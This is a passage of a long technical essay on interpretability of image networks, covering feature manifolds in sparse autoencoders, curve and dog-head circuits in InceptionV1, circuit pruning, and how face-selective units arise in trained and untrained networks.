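The alternative is to treat all the orientations as one feature with a shape, called a feature manifold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe each point on the manifold as defining a direction with a fixed meaning, such as "a curve at 40 degrees". Moving outwards along that direction makes the curve stronger, while moving along the manifold changes its orientation. The manifold is then like an infinite collection of ordinary features, none more basic than the others. Calling it a single feature makes most sense if a point between two others has a meaning between theirs.

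Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. Each SAE divided the circle into arcs, and those with more features produced finer arcs and a slightly lower total loss. In this case we can't learn anything about the data from the number of features, because it only reflects the size of the dictionary.

They also found that this doesn't happen when the points vary in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. Extra features then stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Curves in photographs vary in strength, so this case looks more realistic, yet Gorton's curve features do divide the orientations among themselves. In an SAE with 7,680 features trained on all of mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of features pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest neighbour. These features may divide up manifolds,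 or some may be plain duplicates. The penalty doesn't discourage duplicates, since two copies at 0.5 add as much to it as one at 1.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two good ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. A small group of features can span the whole shape and stay active everywhere on it, or many features can each cover one region. They found that SAEs mix the two, with many overlapping features of uneven selectivity. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must still preserve the shape across its features collectively, but no single feature shows it. Bhalla and colleagues also acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

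### One block for every orientation

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues, a team that included Cammarata, published a dictionary designed for such shapes. Each entry in their block-sparse featurizer is a block of several directions instead of one, and the penalty counts active blocks:

$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_g z_gD_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of blocks with } z_g\neq 0)$$

*D*_g holds the directions of block *g*, and *z*_g holds the activation's coordinates along them. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the version used on InceptionV1 keeps a fixed number of blocks, choosing those with the longest coordinate vectors. The length indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which variant of it. The penalty for a curve is the same at any orientation within the block, so the method isn't pushed to split the circle of orientations into arcs.

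The first test of the method used artificial data, made by summing known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93 to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. Since the data were built to match the method's assumptions, this shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split the loop into Fourier modes, which are circular motions at different speeds. In idealised form, for a curve at orientation θ:

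$$m(\theta)=\sum_{\omega}r_\omega\big[\cos(\omega\theta)\,u_\omega+\sin(\omega\theta)\,v_\omega\big]$$

As the curve makes one full rotation, mode ω circles exactly ω times in its own plane, spanned by *u* and *v*. The first three modes account for 89% of the variance.

| Mode | Share in the block | Share in the network's raw response | Repeats after | Position at 90° | Position at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
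| 1 | 59% | 44% | 360° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 2 | 18% | 26% | 180° | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | 12% | 17% | 120° | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Mode 1 gives the curve's full orientation. Mode 2 gives the tilt but not which way the curve bends, so an arch and a bowl have the same position. Three different orientations share each position in mode 3, so it can't identify an orientation alone, but its position changes three times as fast as mode 1's when the curve rotates, which helps separate similar curves. With the block's mix of three modes, two curves 10 degrees apart are about 1.6 times as far from each other as they would be if all the variance were in mode 1. Anthropic had suggested that networks might bend manifolds through extra dimensions to get this kind of separation, and that what looks like noise beyond the first few dimensions might be essential.

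The second mode could explain why some units respond again at 180 degrees. Suppose a unit's input is 0.4 cos θ + 0.6 cos 2θ, where θ is the angle from its preferred orientation. The input is 1 at 0 degrees, −0.6 at 90 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. After the ReLU, the unit has a strong peak at 0 degrees and a weak one at 180 degrees, like the early curve detectors in mixed3a. Fel and colleagues apply this explanation to the units in some curve families that repeat every 180 degrees. It describes their tuning well, but it is an interpretation and does not test how those units get their input.

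Fourier modes can describe any closed loop, so the higher modes might have come from noise. To check, the team kept the first mode of the layer's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. Modes 2 and 3 then each had only 0.04% of the variance. The higher modes therefore come from the network. They make up an even larger share of its raw response than they do in the block.

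### Ten detectors or one variable

A simplified family of ten units illustrates how the two descriptions relate. The units' preferred orientations are 36 degrees apart, starting at 0. Each unit computes ReLU(cos(d) − 0.7), where d is the difference between the curve's orientation and the unit's preferred orientation.

| Curve | Unit at 36° | Unit at 72° | Unit at 108° | Other units | (cos, sin) |
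|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72° | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0 | (0.31, 0.95) |
| 80° | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 | (0.17, 0.98) |
| 90° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | (0, 1) |

A curve at 90 degrees activates only the units at 72 and 108 degrees, by about 0.25 each. The pair (0, 1) represents the same orientation. No unit prefers 90 degrees, but we can work out the orientation from the two equal activations. Even if the unit at 108 degrees were missing, a curve at 108 degrees would activate the units at 72 and 144 degrees by 0.11 each. Similarly, the layer probably already represented the orientations of Gorton's new features, in combinations of units that nobody had listed.

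One reason to treat curve orientation as a single continuous variable is that the number of detectors is arbitrary. Ten units cover the full circle of orientations in InceptionV1, an SAE finds more features, and a larger SAE might find more still. *Curve detectors* also reports overlapping tuning curves, which separate samples of a continuous quantity would produce. The detectors' weights are rotated versions of one another, so one rule describes the whole family.

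The case for ten detectors is that the network computes with units, since the ReLU and the next layer's weights both apply to each unit separately. Narrow detectors also give a more precise signal to a later unit that needs a particular curve at a particular place, such as a circle detector. Each of the simplified units responds over only about 91 degrees, whereas any weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ is above zero for half of all orientations.

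The block results are weaker evidence for choosing between these descriptions than they first appear. Ten units span at most ten dimensions, so a block of 16 can hold all of them. Rotating a curve through 360 degrees also produces a closed loop in any set of units. Overlapping detectors would also produce the Fourier modes. For the ten simplified units, the first four modes carry 47, 32, 16 and 5% of the variance, close to the 44, 26, 17 and 7% in InceptionV1's raw response. A different threshold would change these figures, but bell-shaped tuning curves generally produce several low modes. The noise test rules out noise, but it can't rule out ten separate detectors.

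The block does add evidence, because a method with no labels put all the orientations into one entry. Together with the regular weights, this makes "curve, with an orientation" the better catalogue entry. The ten detectors were each labelled correctly, but it would be a mistake to count them as ten separate features, or to treat a gap between two of them as an orientation the network can't represent.

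Fel and colleagues describe their work on InceptionV1 as purely statistical, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the loop as a single variable. A direct test would be to give the network an image with no curve, set the block to 90 degrees, and check whether later circle detectors respond as they do to a real curve.

### Blocks in a recent vision transformer

To check whether curves were a special case, Fel and colleagues applied their method to the final layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained without human labels. Each concept used two to four dimensions on average, even when its block had 16 available. This counts the directions a concept occupies, which can exceed the number of things that vary. For example, points on a circle differ only in angle, but the circle needs two directions.

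To compare blocks with SAEs, the team calculated how many bits each needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total covers a list of the active entries, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Blocks save the most bits on the list of active entries. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096, each with three directions, takes about 81 bits, while identifying 24 separate features out of the same 12,288 directions takes about 247.

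With the same version of the method as on the curves, blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity, and blocks of two to four directions did best. The exact best size is less certain, because the differences near it were small and in a version with fewer constraints it ranged from one to three, where one is an ordinary SAE. The team trusts the general trend more than any particular number.

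Some blocks vary in ways that are easy to see. Moving through one block changed its feature visualisation smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. To look for blocks that track physical properties, the team rendered twelve 3D objects, including a teapot and a cow, while moving an artificial sun around them. One block tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another the amount of cast shadow, whatever the object was. The team chose these two from thousands of blocks because they matched the lighting best, but their consistency across objects makes a chance match unlikely. They are weaker evidence that blocks are necessary, because the light block's length alone tracked the brightness, and a single number could do the same.

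SAEs also do better on DINOv3 than the bit counts might suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested how well SAE features pick out ten kinds of object, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. For tench, a fish, the best single feature of one SAE scored 0.45, and requiring five features to be active together raised this to 0.77. But a single feature of a Top-K SAE gave the best score for 12 of 15 concepts, which comprised these ten objects and five ratings of written reviews. A poor match between one feature and one concept can therefore come from the type of SAE as well as from the concept's shape.

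Both kinds of dictionary depend on choices made before training. An SAE's features change with its size and penalty. A block-sparse featurizer gives every concept the same number of directions and assumes that each concept fits in a small flat subspace. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to suit language and video less well. Their only causal evidence comes from SDXL, an image generator, where they set a "pretzel" block to different values that it takes in real use, and the shape of the generated pretzel changed accordingly.

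## Eyes, dog heads and cars

The tiny curve detectors in conv2d2 feed into detectors for larger curves and into the small circle and eye detectors in mixed3a. Crude detectors for very small heads follow in mixed3b. From mixed4a onwards, some units detect dog heads by combining eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

The evidence for this chain varies from link to link.

| Link | Main evidence |
|---|---|
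| Tiny curves and circles to small circles and eyes (mixed3a) | Weights |
| Small eyes to very small heads (mixed3b) | Inference from pictures and the order of the layers |
| Head parts to dog heads facing left or right (mixed3b to mixed4b) | Weights between units whose labels come mostly from pictures |
| Heads facing left and right to heads facing either way | Weights, including where in the image each input excites the unit |

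Even the first link depends partly on pictures. The weights show that a unit adds up small curves around a point, but only photographs can show whether it responds specifically to eyes or equally well to buttons. Pictures can easily suggest the wrong label, as with unit 143 of mixed4a, which looks like a dog-head detector but detects fur.

Parts also don't always appear in earlier layers than wholes. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* show wheels in mixed4c, the same layer as a car detector, and dog snouts in mixed4d, after the first dog heads. Some of these later units may detect larger or more specific versions of parts that earlier layers detect.

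### Dogs facing left and dogs facing right

ImageNet has about a hundred dog categories that InceptionV1 must distinguish, which probably explains why so many of its units respond to dog features. A network trained on photographs of rooms and landscapes would need such units much less, so this part of the catalogue reflects ImageNet as well as the network.

Olah and colleagues traced one circuit among these units through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Their diagram links 14 units, including some that respond to dog heads facing left and matching units that respond to heads facing right. At each step, the units for one direction excite later units for the same direction and inhibit those for the opposite direction. The circuit ends in units that respond to heads facing either way.

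In this pattern, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases", the network detects two cases separately and then responds to either. The complex Gabor units of conv2d1 do something similar when they respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

Because of the inhibition, the circuit also behaves somewhat like an XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In a simplified version, let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let *w* be the strength of the inhibition. The final unit computes

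$$U=\max(0,\;L-wR)+\max(0,\;R-wL)$$

| Image | *L* | *R* | *U* with *w* = 0 | *U* with *w* = 0.5 | *U* with *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Head facing right | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Head with a snout on each side | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With strong inhibition, the unit doesn't respond to the impossible head with two snouts, but with weaker inhibition it responds to that head more than to a real one. Whether the circuit acts as an XOR therefore depends on the sizes of its weights as well as its structure. A full XOR would also have trouble with a dog facing the camera, since such a head probably provides similar evidence for both sides.

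The network could have detected dogs in a much cruder way, with a single unit that added up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its receptive field. That unit would respond to heads facing left or right without separate pathways, but it would respond just as well to a jumble of the same parts. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate solution.

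The positions of the weights are the best evidence that these units detect arranged parts rather than a jumble. Some units in mixed4b detect a head together with a neck, and the head units in mixed4a excite them only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, a unit that accepts heads facing either way has a region of positive weights for each direction, and the two regions extend from the centre in opposite directions. A left-facing head excites the unit when it lies to the right of the centre, and a right-facing head when it lies to the left, so the snout ends up in the same place either way.

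Olah and colleagues acknowledge that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct routes, which bypass the left and right pathways. If those routes are strong, a scrambled dog face could still activate the detectors despite these weights. Measuring the detectors' responses to scrambled faces would help show how much the separate pathways matter.

Olah and colleagues left the most direct test, editing the weights, for a later article. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For the dog circuit, removing the inhibition between the two pathways should make the final units respond more to heads with features of both directions. Removing the left-facing pathway should make them respond mainly to right-facing heads. If the units still responded to heads facing either way, much of their response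 would be coming through the direct routes.

### Cars stored among dogs

Unit 447 of mixed4c detects cars. Its strongest inputs include three units in mixed4b, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite unit 447 near the top of its receptive field, and wheels excite it near the bottom. Windows near the bottom or wheels near the top inhibit it (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*).

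Suppose each part contributes +1 in the right half of the receptive field and −1 in the wrong half. An upright car gives 1 + 1 = 2. An overturned car gives −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. The front of an office building has windows at both the top and the bottom, so it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Without the negative weights, the building would activate the unit half as strongly as a car.

The car detector, unit 447, feeds several units in the next layer, mixed4d, that mainly detect dogs, including units 241, 277 and 417, rather than the better car detector one would expect. Olah and colleagues present this as an example of superposition, which they think saves units. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

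For example, suppose three units each detect a different dog feature, and a car adds 0.6 to the activation of all three. A later car unit adds up the three activations and subtracts 1. A later unit for the first dog feature subtracts half of each of the other two activations from the first. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

| Image | Three activations | Car unit | First dog unit |
|---|---|---|---|
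| First dog feature | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Car and first dog feature | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| First and second dog features | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Three units can represent four features as long as only one feature is present at a time. When two dog features occur together, the car unit activates even though there is no car. A real network would need a better code, because a photograph of a dog probably activates many dog units at once.

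Olah and colleagues argue that the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs in unit 447 and then mixed them again. Mixed units would have been hard to avoid if the network had been unable to tell cars from dogs.

This is good evidence that the mixing doesn't come from a failure to distinguish cars from dogs, but weaker evidence that it benefits the network. Dog detectors are common in these layers, so even a car signal that spread to other units more or less at random would often reach dog units. To show that the arrangement saves units, researchers would have to find a later unit that recovers the car signal from the mixture.

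Unit 4e:55, one layer further on, responds to both cats and cars. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The difference shows how much a label can depend on which pictures people look at. The weights from mixed4d could show whether the unit's response to cars comes through the dog units there.

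### Why the evidence gets thinner

Synthetic tests are harder for dog heads than for curves, because a dog's head varies in breed, fur, lighting, expression and viewing angle. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model from different angles. This would test how a unit responds to the direction a head faces, but testing whether it responds to dogs in general would take many 3D models.

They expect circuits to make up for this, because reading weights takes no more effort in a late layer than in an early one. That is true of a single step, but the chance of a wrong label grows with the length of the chain. If each of five labels had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

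The number of possible routes also grows very quickly. Ignoring positions, about 126 million routes lead from the 480 units of mixed3b through mixed4a and mixed4b to any one unit of mixed4c. The 14 units in the dog-head diagram allow at most 48 routes to each of its two mixed4c units. Those may be the important ones, but the diagram is not enough to show that.

Some strong routes also cancel each other. In the dog circuit, an eye that feeds both pathways would excite each one and inhibit it through the other, so its total effect on the final unit could be close to zero. Liu and colleagues found such cancellation in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One of its units was active on images of the digit 3 but barely affected the network's score for "3", because strong positive and negative routes nearly cancelled out. A researcher who measured only the unit's total effect would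 have wrongly concluded that it had little to do with that score.

Liu and colleagues also developed a search that finds the strongest routes without checking every one. It worked on a network with 10²⁸ routes, though that network was much simpler than InceptionV1. Their results on image classifiers don't include the dog-head circuit.

### Pruning a network down to one unit

Hamblin and colleagues used the car circuit to explain the need for their pruning method, which deletes the connections that matter least to a chosen unit. Even if the three inputs in the car diagram were the only important ones, the diagram would not explain how earlier layers detect wheels and windows.

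Their preferred version of the method estimates how much each connection matters to a chosen unit *f* by multiplying two numbers:

$$s_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the signal that connection *i* carries, and the derivative is how fast *f* changes as that signal changes. If the signal is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, removing the connection should lower *f* by roughly 0.6. The method averages the size of this estimate over positions, then adds up the averages over many images.

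Pruning results can contradict a label based on pictures. The AlexNet unit that Hamblin and colleagues reduced to 13 grids of weights has an elaborate feature visualisation, but its pruned circuit mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre. The pruned unit's activations closely follow the original ones, so the simpler description is probably more accurate.

Pruning can also test whether a polysemantic unit like 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars because of a hidden property they share. If so, the same connections should produce both responses. If the unit has two separate meanings, each should have its own connections.

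Hamblin and colleagues studied a unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once for cylinders. As they removed more connections, each circuit kept the response it was pruned for much longer than it kept the other response. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer connections but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead divided a mixture of both kinds of image at random and pruned for each half, the two circuits were nearly the same, so the separation didn't come from the pruning itself. A unit that responds to monkey faces and written text also split into two circuits.

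This is strong evidence that some units have separate meanings. It comes from a version of AlexNet that the researchers had trained further to use fewer connections, which lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. That training might have made the circuits easier to separate.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found similar cases in ResNets, a later family of convolutional networks. For each unit in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and used the same product of signal and derivative to calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributed. They then sorted the images into two groups by these contributions. One unit's images split into lipstick and boars, and another's into hairy dogs and mazes.

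Sorting by contributions gave more coherent groups than sorting by the layer's activations. This makes sense because contributions reflect only what the chosen unit uses, rather than everything in the photograph that activates the layer. But the method always produces as many groups as the researchers ask for, so a split doesn't prove that a unit has two meanings. Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and say that tests with people would be useful.

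### Pruning a network down to one category

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) pruned AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 output categories to find the circuit that recognises that category. They replaced each category's output with the output of its pruned circuit and measured how well the network still recognised the category. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the original score.

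Removing connections often improved the score. At its peak, the median circuit reached 188% of the original score with 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that in the full network, pathways for different categories interfere with each other, and that inhibition is needed to manage this interference.

A follow-up, Andrade and Konkle's *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (2025), used a different procedure and removed fewer connections. It subtracted false alarms from the score, so that a circuit couldn't do well just by giving its category too often, and stopped pruning when the score fell below a threshold. The resulting circuits kept roughly half of the connections and scored 47.5% on new images, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Most pairs of categories used very similar circuits, though a few pairs had little in common.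 A diagram of one category's circuit in AlexNet therefore mostly shows connections that other categories use too.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that changing a few of the images used to find a circuit can also change the circuit unpredictably. To get more stable results, they ran a pruning method 1,000 times, leaving out a random 60% or so of the images each time, and kept only the channels that the method chose in more than 95% of runs. With these settings, they could guarantee at 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one image wouldn't change whether a channel they had kept belongs to the circuit.

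On 100 ImageNet categories, their circuits used about a third of the channels in a large ResNet and recognised 95% of the images, while the full network recognised 78%. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own category, so a circuit that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100% on digital watches. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% and the circuits recognised 94%. This large jump suggests that much of the gain comes from removing the channels that support other answers.

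Automatic methods can also produce more circuits than anyone has time to study by hand. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) shows 20 circuits from a ResNet for a single image, each meant to represent one concept in that image.

In the digital watch circuit in *Certified Circuits*, the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard hands and wrists as misleading cues and count the removal of these channels as an improvement. Whether it is one depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If the full network uses wrists as evidence for watches, a circuit without those channels leaves out part of how the network recognises a watch.

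## Face detectors

ImageNet has categories for dogs but none for human faces, yet networks trained on it still develop units that respond to faces. To find out what produces these units, researchers have removed possible causes one at a time, first the labels, then the photographs of faces, and finally the training itself.

### Learning from unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a deep sparse autoencoder without labels on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to rebuild its input while keeping most groups of units inactive. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. An ordinary face-detection program found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches that the team sampled from these frames.

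The team then tested each unit on 37,000 other images, 13,026 of which showed faces. They classified an image as showing a face when the unit's activation passed a threshold, and they kept the best of 20 thresholds.

| What gives the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "not a face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit of a one-layer network | 71% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters sampled from the training images | 74% |
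| Best unit of the network without its contrast-normalising steps | 78.5% |
| Best unit of the full network | 81.7% |

A single linear filter achieves more than half of the improvement over always answering "not a face". The faces in the test came from one photo collection and the other images from ImageNet, so a filter could score well by exploiting differences in framing or background. The best unit's 7.7-point lead over the best filter is better evidence of a face detector, and it depends on training images that contain faces. When Le's team removed the images in which a detection program found a face and trained the network again, its best unit did no better than the linear filters.

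The unit was still a poor detector by practical standards. Its 18.3% error rate means about 6,800 mistakes, and if all of those were missed faces, it would have found only 48% of the faces. It did respond consistently when the team shifted, resized or turned a small set of faces. This is more impressive than it would be in a convolutional network, because Le's network had separate weights at every position, so it couldn't reuse one filter across the image.

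A face detector can develop without labels. The network also had units that responded to cat faces and human bodies, which are common on YouTube too.

### The face channel in AlexNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found a face unit in a network trained on ImageNet's object labels and almost identical to AlexNet. They built a program that shows every channel's activations live as a user moves in front of a webcam. Channel 151 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer kept responding to faces as their size, pose, lighting and surroundings changed.

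The nine training images that activated channel 151 most strongly all showed human faces. But the channel also responded to a cat and to lions, so "human face" would have been the wrong label. Channel 2 responded most strongly to dog faces. More surprisingly, it also responded to the flowers on a blanket, although none of its top nine images contained flowers.

Yosinski and colleagues think the network learns to detect faces because a face provides useful partial information about the object in the picture. For example, a face might make "sunglasses" a more likely answer than "coral reef". Ablating channel 151 would test this idea. If it is right, accuracy should fall most in the categories whose photographs often include people. Watching a channel live is a quick way to try many conditions, but it doesn't give a rate of false alarms or missed faces, so nobody can compare channel 151 directly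 with Le's unit.

### Training without faces

ImageNet has no face category, but many of its photographs contain faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed these photographs. An automatic detector and then two people searched for the faces of humans and other primates, including faces in cartoons and artwork. The team trained a new AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images, in 736 categories, and compared it with an ordinary AlexNet.

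Researchers looked for channels in the last convolutional layer that responded more strongly to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, with a statistically significant difference between faces and the second-strongest category.

| | Ordinary AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
| Average response to faces, divided by the response to the runner-up | 3.63 | 1.29 |
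| Accuracy at recognising a face as a face | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | Yes | No |

Five more networks trained without faces had one or two face-selective channels each. These channels are weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a network can develop a face module without seeing faces. The layer has 256 channels and the test had 205 categories, so even if preferences were random, an average of 1.25 channels would respond most strongly to any given category. One or two face channels is about what we'd expect by chance, although requiring a significant lead makes the test somewhat stricter. A channel that responds only 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to some other object is also hardly a face detector, given that the ratio reached 6.66 in the ordinary AlexNet.

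Xu's team obtained the two accuracy figures for each network by training new final layers on labelled faces. The figures therefore show that features learned from objects contain enough information to recognise faces, but not that face recognition emerges from objects alone. The screening also didn't target cats and dogs, so the network probably still saw many animal faces, which have eyes above a nose and a mouth.

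*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes the same experiment on macaques, whose caregivers wore masks throughout the animals' first year. Brain scans then showed no face regions, though regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. When the animals later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys. Xu and colleagues note that face-deprived monkeys had weak and variable responses to faces in the same part of the brain. Strong selectivity for faces seems to require seeing them, in both the monkeys and the networks.

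### Networks with random weights

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) initialized AlexNet with random weights 100 times. They found an average of 250 face-selective units in the last convolutional layer of these untrained networks, with a standard deviation of 63.

Baek's team counted 250 face-selective units in a layer of an untrained AlexNet, treating each position in a channel as a separate unit. The layer has 256 channels with 13 × 13 = 169 positions each, which makes 43,264 units. The selective ones are 0.6% of the total, or about one per channel on average. No channel contributed a disproportionate share, and the same filter could be selective at one position but not at another. Baek's results show that an untrained AlexNet has positions that favour faces, but not that it has a face channel like Yosinski's channel 151, which responds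 to a face in many parts of the image.

A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to 200 images of faces than to the images in each other class, such as hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The threshold was *P* < 0.001. The team measured the strength of the preference with a face-selectivity index:

$$\mathrm{FSI}=\frac{\bar R_{\text{face}}-\bar R_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{face}}^2+\sigma_{\text{other}}^2)/2}}$$

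Here *R̄* is the average response and *σ* its standard deviation. A unit can pass the significance test even if its preference is small. Suppose its responses to faces and to flowers both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0.5 apart, so the index is 0.5. With 200 images of each, the difference is five times its standard error, which is easily significant. But using this unit alone to tell faces from flowers, we'd be right only 60% of the time.

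Chance differences between the sampled images can't explain why 250 units passed the test. If every unit responded equally to all the classes, about 22 of the 43,264 would pass against any given class, and far fewer would pass against all of them.

A more serious worry is that faces might differ from the other images in some simple way, such as brightness. To prevent this, Baek's team matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, put every object on a scrambled background, and checked that images were about equally similar within each class. They also tested the units on scrambled faces and on "texforms", which keep a face's texture but destroy its layout. The units responded to these no more than to other objects. The units did respond to new faces, from images the team had held back and from three other sources.

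These controls rule out brightness, texture and separate facial features as the main explanation, but not the coarse layout of a face. When the team reconstructed each unit's preferred image, the result resembled an average face. Among thousands of random weight patterns, a few will happen to match any layout that many images share. In the network that the team examined most closely, more units were selective for horns (772) than for faces (465). The team also found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose images produced more tightly clustered responses tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59.

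Baek and colleagues compared the units with 158 neurons from monkeys and found no significant difference in their typical selectivity, but a second test, which compares whole distributions, showed a difference. The units also responded less to inverted faces, but so would almost any unit chosen for its response to upright ones.

Baek's team found that training on ImageNet lowered the average index of the face-selective units. This can be consistent with the strong face channels in trained networks, because Baek's team averaged over every position that passed the test, while Xu's team counted whole channels and found four with a strong preference. The index rose when Baek's team added a labelled face category to ImageNet, but the added images came from the study's own set of faces, so the network was trained on the kind of picture used to test it.

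### Adding a face task

Two later studies trained networks on faces explicitly, so neither can show face detectors emerging from objects alone.

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects and trained only the last layer of each to separate about 13,000 faces from as many objects. All five exceeded 97% accuracy. When shown illusory faces, such as food arranged to look like a face, the networks labelled 13 to 20% of them as faces, compared with 5 to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning real faces upside down lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, while turning objects upside down didn't lower it in any network.

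Zhao and colleagues take this as support for the theory that face processing comes from general object recognition. The frozen layers clearly supply useful features, but the preference for upright faces could come from the last layer, which had just been trained on thousands of mostly upright ones. Xu's result also suggests this, since the channels that had never learned from faces responded about equally to upright and inverted ones. In a second experiment, Zhao's team excluded animals from the first stage of training and found similar effects, which addresses the problem of cat and dog faces.

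Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* why a network would process faces separately from other things. They trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, without reserving any part of the design for either task. The networks developed separate systems for the two tasks, and also separated other visual categories to varying degrees.

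This result helps explain why brains might have face regions without an innate plan, because two tasks that need different features may work better with separate systems. It is less relevant to AlexNet's channel 151, which developed without a face task. Detecting a face is also much easier than recognising whose it is, and may not need a separate system.

### Recognising individual people

Detecting faces can conflict with identifying people, because a face detector should respond similarly to all faces, while a unit that helps identify people has to respond differently to different people. Xu and colleagues found that a network trained without faces was worse than an ordinary AlexNet at detecting faces but better at telling people apart. The ordinary AlexNet represented faces as more similar to each other and less similar to bowling pins, which neither network had been trained to recognise.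 Representing faces as more similar makes them easier to distinguish from objects but harder to distinguish from one another.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, looked for units that help identify people. They took a version of the convolutional network VGG-16 trained to recognise people and showed it ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. They called a unit identity-selective if its response differed between celebrities by more than chance would explain.

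By this definition, even the first layers had many identity-selective units. Wang and colleagues suggest that these units responded to simple properties, such as contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up, which happened to differ between the celebrities. A unit that responds to red lipstick, for example, would count as identity-selective without representing a particular person. The team therefore also picked out units whose response to one or more celebrities clearly stood out from the average. The share of these units that responded to several celebrities, rather than just one, grew in the later layers.

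The identity-selective units carried general information about faces. A simple classifier using only these units could tell apart 50 other celebrities, and cartoon, inverted and two-tone versions of the original faces, though less accurately. It could barely tell kinds of object apart. The remaining units were of no use for recognising people.

Ablation showed that the network didn't depend on having one unit per person. Removing all the units that responded to a single celebrity did about as much damage as removing a random 10% of all units, and removing those that responded to several did even less damage. The network still recognised people well in both cases. It probably identifies a face from a pattern across many units, so "identity-selective" fairly describes what a unit contributes but doesn't mean that the unit is a detector for a particular person.

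Cells in the monkey brain seem to work in a similar way. Macaques have several "face patches", small areas in the inferotemporal cortex where most cells respond more to faces than to other things. Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), described each face as a list of numbers for its shape and appearance, and found that a cell's firing rate follows a weighted sum of them. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the formula:

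$$r=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c_0$$

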